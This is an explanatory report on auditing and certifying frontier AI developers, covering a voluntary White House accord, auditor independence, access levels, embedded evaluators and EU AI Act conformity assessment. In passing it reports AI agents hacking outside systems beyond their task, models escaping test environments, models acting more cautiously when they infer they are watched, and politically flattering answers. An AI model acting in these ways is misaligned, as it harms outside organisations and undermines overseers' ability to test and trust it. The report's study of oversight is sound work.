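1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
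2. **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also ensures that the company fixes what they find.

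The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

This is close to the three lines model, but with the second line missing or merged into another line. The internal team looks like an internal audit department, and the fourth commitment refers to internal auditors, but the team must also make sure that problems get fixed. It can remain independent if it only follows up on fixes, but if it directs them, it becomes part of management and, under the Chartered IIA's rule, can no longer give an independent opinion on the result.

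The commitment to monitor models during training is valuable, because it should also cover powerful models that a company never releases.

#### A voluntary promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers. Trump also doubted that outsiders could easily inspect such complex models, though he had just signed a commitment to outside audits.

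The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished", as Basu (2026) put it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

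A public promise can still put some pressure on a company, because journalists, investors and customers can ask whether the company has kept it. But companies varied widely in how well they kept the earlier voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The accord also binds only the companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

#### What the accord leaves undefined

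Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring a demanding auditor with wide access, or by hiring a firm that had helped to design the controls and agreed to look at only a few of them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

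The phrase "auditor or evaluator" widens the gap. An evaluator might spend weeks trying to make a model produce a dangerous recipe without asking how the company handles warnings from its staff. An auditor trained in corporate controls might review how those warnings are handled but never test the model. Desai argues that a proper assessment needs both kinds of expertise.

None of the four commitments requires publication either. The signatories wrote that the layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A hospital that rents a model would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

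### The deadlines set in December

The September document contained no dates. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force has no statutory authority, so it can only ask for dates (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

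On December 3, 2026, the force met the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed. It listed SpaceX in place of xAI, both of them Musk's companies. Stan sets out five commitments:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
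| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

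The dates also fall in an awkward order. An auditor needs criteria, but a company may hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards exist. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be assessing its own work, and if the company writes them alone, it can choose standards it already meets. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, because the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

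The statement also describes the auditor's job differently. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls worked. In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models continuously or testing them directly. The December wording may be loose, but the two jobs need different contracts and access.

By early December, none of these deadlines had arrived. The contracts will be more informative than the announcements, especially about who chooses what the auditor examines and who may read the report.

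### Do more checks catch more faults?

Several layers of checks can catch faults that a single check would miss. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 faults and each of three checkers misses 20% of the faults they examine. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first checker misses 200 faults, the second misses 40 of those, and the third misses 8 of those 40. Together, the three miss 0.8% of the faults.

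That result depends on the checkers making unrelated mistakes. If they share a blind spot and all miss the same 200 faults, the second and third checkers catch nothing more, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

Most real arrangements probably lie in between. Suppose the company's records omit 100 faults, so that nobody who relies on those records can find them. Each checker also misses 100 of the other 900 faults, independently of the others. Each still misses 200 in total, but the three together now miss about 101.

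An additional layer of audit helps mainly by bringing new information. A fourth checker who read the same records would find about one more fault, while someone with a separate source of information, such as direct access to the model or a conversation with a worried engineer, might find many of the 100 hidden faults.

The accord's layers look weak on this point because the internal team works for the company, the outside auditor sees what the company agrees to show, and the board committee reads reports from both. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of AI developers still lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. They accept that much of this information is legitimately confidential, but think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework".

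Financial ties can also make the layers fail together. The energy company Enron had internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board audit committee, but it still collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also did internal audit work for it, so two of the layers depended on one firm and the fees Enron paid it. In 2002, Congress barred accounting firms from doing both jobs for the same listed company. It also made the board's audit committee, rather than the executives, responsible for hiring and paying the outside auditor. The accord's four commitments include no such rules for AI, so a developer's executives could choose its auditor. Researchers already dispute whether auditors embedded inside a company can stay independent.

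The arithmetic also assumes that someone fixes every fault a checker finds. Basu recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, the inner layer had detected the problem, and more detection would not have helped unless the warning had also reached someone able to overrule the executives. The accord's board committee could fill that role, provided that staff can report to it without going through the people they are complaining about.

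Stacked checks are still useful. Even in the example with incomplete records, three checkers missed about half as many faults as one. An outside auditor may also bring the board an employee's warning that was ignored inside the company. But a company would probably gain more from one board-appointed auditor who can inspect any system without notice than from several who read the same prepared documents.

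A government tester would be less dependent on the developer, which would not be paying the tester's salary. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' own evaluations with independent assessments and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for such tests. The government would still need legal power to choose what it tests, because otherwise the developer could hand over a safer version of the model than the one its own staff use.

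## What makes an audit reliable

A reliable auditor needs independence from the organization it audits, access to the relevant evidence and the competence to interpret it. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a consultancy could miss a serious fault because it fears losing the client, a university group could miss the same fault because it can only use the public product, and an accounting firm could miss it because it has never attacked a language model.

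### Independence: who pays, chooses, sets the scope and publishes

A company being audited can choose the auditor, pay the auditor, set the audit's scope and decide what the public may read. It can give up one of these powers and keep the other three, so calling the audit "independent" means little unless the company explains which powers it has given up.

An auditor's fee should at least not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule too weak by itself, because an auditor may still hope that a favorable report will bring in the next contract. In other industries, a common warning sign is a single client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. An auditor that specializes in frontier models would struggle to stay below that limit because so few companies train them. With five equal clients, each would provide 20% of the firm's fees.

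A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, even if someone else pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to make this harder. Developers and evaluators negotiate their contracts privately, and outsiders sometimes don't learn who the evaluator was.

A developer that controls an audit's scope can determine the result in advance. If it asks only for tests of a model's biological knowledge, the auditor won't discover that the company protects the model poorly against theft. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

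The most open conflict has been over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Still, evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions about companies that have shown them confidential material. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument using non-public documents, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

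### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment provides stronger evidence about who should pay auditors than scandals such as Enron, which most arguments on the question rely on.

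Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution. An audit team could handle at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

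The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly moved the other 233 to a new one, which made four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
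3. **Backchecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

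Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

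Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

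The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped these, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those plants' records of past violations.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

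### How far the result carries over to AI

An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a textile plant that does so. The experiment also weakens the common argument that this conflict can be left alone because auditors will protect their reputations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But plants in Gujarat were looking for favourable reports, so a reputation for leniency could win an auditor more business.

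Other parts of the result are harder to apply to AI audits. A backcheck works when a second person can repeat a measurement and compare it with a fixed limit, as the colleges did with particles in the air. An auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates in much the same way. But there is no agreed limit for how likely a model may be to deceive its users, and the developer may have changed the model by the time the second auditor tests it.

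Random assignment also needs a large supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, all qualified to measure the same pollutants. A developer would have much less reason to worry about which auditor it might get if the draw were among three or four AI evaluators.

The most important difference may be the regulator. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once for environmental violations, so an accurate report could be very expensive for a plant. An AI company faces no comparable threat under the White House accord. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

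The experiment therefore gives good reason to pay AI auditors from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work, but much less reason to expect that honest reports alone would make AI companies behave better.

Nobody has yet set up such a fund for frontier AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. Brundage and colleagues call for strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026.

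### Access: what the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of access an auditor can have and the tests each allows. Interviews with staff, which Brundage and colleagues include in their more thorough audits, are another source of evidence.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
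| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The system fails on certain inputs, or fails at a certain rate on inputs like those tested |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how probable the model considered each word | The system resists attacks that use this information to search for weak points |
| White-box | Inspect the weights and internal signals, and retrain the model | The model has, or probably lacks, an ability that ordinary use would not reveal |
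| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and internal test results | The developer built and tested the system in a certain way, and a fault came from a certain decision |
| Staff | Question the people who do the work | The company does, or does not, follow its written procedures |

An auditor needs at least black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as a legal minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works with any kind of model and makes repeated testing easy. It was enough for Metaxa's study of chatbots and abortion law because the study's claim was about the accuracy of the chatbots' answers.

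Testing is much less useful for proving that a system is safe than for finding problems. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 randomly chosen questions and sees no dangerous answer. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.3%. If the public asks the chatbot 10 million questions a day, it could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also covers only ordinary questions, while an attacker will search for unusual ones. Models may also behave differently when they infer who is testing them. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found slightly more cautious answers when models inferred they were talking to AI company staff.

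White-box access helps because the auditor can look for problems inside the model instead of waiting for them to appear in its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals, but might not ask the questions that would reveal the flattery. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish the two groups. If they don't, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to them. These methods are still imperfect, so failing to find a distinction suggests that the model doesn't flatter users this way but doesn't prove it.

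Retraining is another white-box test. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so from the outside, a model that could explain how to make a poison looks much like one that couldn't. But researchers have almost entirely undone such training with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can do the same will learn what the model might do if a thief or a customer modified it.

An auditor with full access to the model still can't see how the company made its decisions. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child abuse images that others had overlooked and that testing a finished model might never have uncovered. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can presumably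 explain which documents matter.

The right level of access depends on the question, as Diakopoulos argues. Having a model's weights helps an auditor find out whether retraining would remove its safeguards. An auditor investigating whether managers ignored a warning needs the managers' emails and has no use for the weights.

Developers object that deep access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run white-box tests remotely without copying the model, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already work on site at nuclear facilities. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, and they may be less of a risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. The technology for secure remote access still needs work. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial involving Anthropic and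 the UK's AI Security Institute that had so far covered only small systems outside commercial use.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report also need to know how much to trust its evidence. Brundage, who works at the auditing organisation AVERI, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Higher levels require more time and access and rely less on the company's own claims.

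| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Carelessness and selective use of good test results | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
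| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

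The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

The scheme's main advantage is that it makes explicit what an auditor has taken on trust. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, but they assume that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That is a large assumption to make about companies competing to release products worth billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels are suitable when a company has strong reasons to cut corners, which seems to describe the frontier developers well. The recommendation of AAL-2 therefore reflects what auditors could soon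 manage more than what the risk requires.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if its proposals are adopted. This is a reason to check the cost estimates against real contracts, but it doesn't make the distinctions between the levels less useful.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). To let outsiders verify this, Amodei proposed that each company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", well beyond a few weeks of testing. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic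 to this step immediately, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent.

The case for embedding is that a test of the finished model comes too late. Amodei was reacting partly to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that its staff use. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so stood to benefit from the idea, but its point about timing is sound.

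#### The danger of capture

Chiodo objects that evaluators with a badge and a desk at the company will make friends there, go to Friday drinks with the staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators would gradually adopt the company's way of thinking.

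This problem can't be avoided entirely, because the contact that makes evaluators sympathetic also gives them their best information. Chiodo's own demand for access to people would create some of the same risk. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent, but those supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. An evaluator invited by Anthropic is in a weaker position. Rotating staff regularly would help, as would having a separate team review the evaluators' conclusions without meeting the people concerned.

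#### The right to redact

Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

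Some redaction is necessary, since a report that explained how to steal a model would do harm. Redacting proprietary information is more troubling because the category could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models. If an evaluator found that Anthropic had shortened a safety test to meet a launch date, the details of the test might well count as proprietary.

A better rule would take the final decision about what to redact away from the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company's board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the full report even when the public gets a shortened one. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also read the full report and could inspect the audit itself. It could then tell the public whether the missing passages would have changed the conclusion.

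#### What the companies did next

In September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, it began giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio.

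OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's offer, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The word "embedded" already refers to different arrangements.

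Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluations with full access may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether each is true. Readers could then see which claims remained unchecked, so they would more easily notice an evaluator's silence.

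### Competence: who is allowed to call themselves an auditor

An audit of a frontier developer requires people who can attack a model, review computer security and understand how a company makes decisions. Assessing biological or chemical risks requires further specialists. Chiodo argues that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, since auditors can't properly audit a role they don't understand.

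Few people have these skills, and many who do have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Strict independence rules could therefore leave too few competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor may not own shares in the company and other team members must disclose theirs. A recent employee could help with a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. This seems reasonable while the field is small, as long as the audit report names the people involved and discloses their interests.

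*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) notes that the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that does not yet exist. Without entry requirements, careless firms can also charge less than careful ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the industry, argues that a credible market would protect conscientious auditors from this kind of competition. In Gujarat, such competition went so far that plants were paying less for an audit than honest measurements cost.

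Three measures in two states try to settle who may do the work:

- **California's SB 813** tells the state's Government Operations Agency to bring together working groups, which will develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the law's term for outside bodies that assess AI.
- **California's AB 1405** creates the state's compulsory registry of AI auditors.
- **Virginia's HB 797** creates no licence yet. It directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of such organisations and recommend legislation, which Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027.

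Transparency Coalition, which testified in favour of the California bills, says that state lawmakers are building on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. A framework for companies does not by itself set out the skills an auditor needs. California's working groups will have to decide, for example, whether an accountant who has never tested a model can lead an audit, or whether a skilled hacker needs training in examining a company's records.

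Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's registry has to exist. So the first firms to do this work may set the profession's customs before any state has decided who is qualified.

Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. They knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to report it, so licensing them would not have solved the problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" that can inspect finished audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of US listed companies since the Enron scandal.

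### Audit washing

Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the auditor has shown it to be. A company can mislead the public this way even if every statement in the audit report is true.

Suppose auditors spend three weeks testing a chatbot through its ordinary interface and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company then announces that "independent experts found no cyber risk". The announcement is broader than the auditors' conclusion, which covered one system, a short period and black-box tests. The auditors did not establish whether the chatbot could help with familiar attacks, whether it would succeed occasionally, or what it could do after someone removed its safeguards.

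Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a correct finding can give a false picture of a company. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product while employees use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Or the auditor may confirm that the public service is secure without checking the computers that store the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the audited service's safeguards.

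The auditor can make such misuse harder by stating what the audit left out and why. Readers learn far more from "We did not examine internal models because the company refused access" than from a list of completed tests. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, since readers cannot interpret the results without this information. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason.

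These measures improve the report, but most people will see only the company's summary of it. The auditor's contract could therefore require the company to state the audit's scope and assurance level in any advertisement that cites it. In the chatbot example, the company would have to mention the three weeks of black-box testing alongside its claim about cyber risk.

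## Certification of AI systems and of the companies that build them

A certificate is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A company that advertises an audit normally chooses how to describe it. Certification limits this freedom because a published standard fixes what the auditor checks, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the standard. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, the general term for procedures that show whether something meets specified requirements. In another form, the manufacturer alone checks its product.

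Some AI certificates cover how a company works, and others cover a single system. A buyer who confuses the two may rely on a check that nobody carried out.

### How a company gets a certificate

A company whose software ranks job applicants might seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that ISO and the IEC published in 2023.

1. **Experts write the standard.** National standards bodies nominate them, and many work for companies that will later use the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the organisation must justify any that it leaves out.
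2. **An accreditation body approves the certifier.** Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. Each EU country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain. Certifiers of management systems have to meet a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, which dates from 2025, adds rules for AI, including what the auditors must know about it.
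3. **The certifier examines the applicant.** Auditors read the company's documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. If the policy is that a person reviews every automatic rejection, the auditors can pick some rejected applicants and ask for the records of those reviews.
4. **The certifier issues the certificate.** Someone outside the audit team makes the decision, after the company has dealt with any serious failing. The certificate lists the activities it covers, which may be a small part of the company's business.
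5. **The certifier repeats the check.** Auditors return every year to look at part of the management system, and they examine all of it again before the certificate expires after three years.
6. **The certifier can withdraw the certificate.** It usually suspends the certificate first, so that the company has some time to put things right.

A firm without accreditation can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and they may look much the same to a customer as those from accredited firms. The customer should therefore ask who accredited the certifier and for which standard.

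### Certifying the company or certifying the product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which a company controls its use of AI. It doesn't show that any given system is safe or fair, because the standard sets no limits for a system to meet.

Suppose the hiring software selects 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women. The company has measured the difference and entered it in its risk register, and a manager has reviewed it and accepted the risk for another quarter. An auditor could find every procedure in working order even though the women's selection rate is only 60% of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold in the US rule of thumb.

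Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2026 it disclosed the four cases in which its models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The certifier's job was to examine how Anthropic managed risks. A company can manage risks in an orderly way and still connect a test machine to the internet by mistake, so these cases do not necessarily mean that the certifier was careless.

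Product certification examines the AI system itself. The certifier compares the system's design documents and test results with the requirements for that kind of product, and may run its own tests. The certifier needs a different accreditation, usually under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers working under the EU's AI Act because they examine technical documentation as well as audit management.

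Management certificates have one advantage, since findings about a company's routines go out of date more slowly than findings about a system. A hospital choosing a supplier benefits from knowing that someone has checked how the supplier handles complaints and incidents, but it has to find out separately whether the product works.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company may sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Who does the assessment depends on what the system is for. For most of the uses the Act itself lists, the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) does it alone.

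| Type of system | Who assesses it | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
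| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

A notified body is a certifier that a national authority has checked and formally reported to the European Commission and the other member states. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains that only notified bodies may carry out the outside assessments under the Act. A public authority takes the notified body's place when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

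#### When the provider checks itself

In the self-assessment procedure, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system does too, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Because no outsider takes part, the result is not a certificate in the sense used here, and a company can lawfully sell hiring software in the EU that nobody else has examined.

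Self-assessment is partly a practical choice, because few certifiers know how to assess a hiring algorithm and compulsory outside checks would create a long queue. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other listed uses later, and under the Act it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But the uses left to self-assessment include some of those most likely to leave a person without a job, a loan or a place at university. Limited capacity is a good reason to phase in outside checks, but a weaker reason to do without them permanently.

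#### When a notified body checks the system

The provider applies to one notified body of its choice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the application includes the provider's quality management documents and a written declaration that the provider has not submitted the same application to another notified body. This declaration stops providers from applying to several notified bodies at once and choosing the most favorable decision.

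The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It may inspect the data the provider used to train and test the system. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run its own. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable means have failed. These powers go well beyond the black-box testing that most outside evaluators of AI have been limited to.

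If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years, or five if the system is part of a product with its own safety law. It then audits the provider periodically. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct this in time.

#### AI inside regulated products

For a medical device or a lift, the AI Act uses the assessment procedure in the product's own law, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to go through two assessments. As a result, AI in such a product counts as high-risk by this route only if the product's law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that the older laws sorted products by their ordinary dangers, without regard to whether adding AI would make them more dangerous.

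Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An error might kill the patient, but manufacturers of custom-made devices mostly don't need an outside assessment, so the software can fall outside the high-risk category. That seems a real gap, since AI makes it much easier to tailor medical products to one person. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more to supervise if more products needed outside assessment, but their reading of the law doesn't depend on that interest.

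They also found that many product laws allow procedures in which nobody audits the manufacturer's quality management. The EU largely addressed this in July 2026 with a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires assessments of AI in these products to include the quality management system. BSI (2026), a certifier, had complained that a draft removed the provisions that let notified bodies examine a manufacturer's training and test data, but the final text contains them.

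The amendments also settle which procedure applies when a system falls into two categories. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, like the triage assistant described earlier, is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, for which providers normally assess their own systems. If the software is also a medical device, the provider must now follow the medical device procedure, which usually involves a notified body. The EU also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

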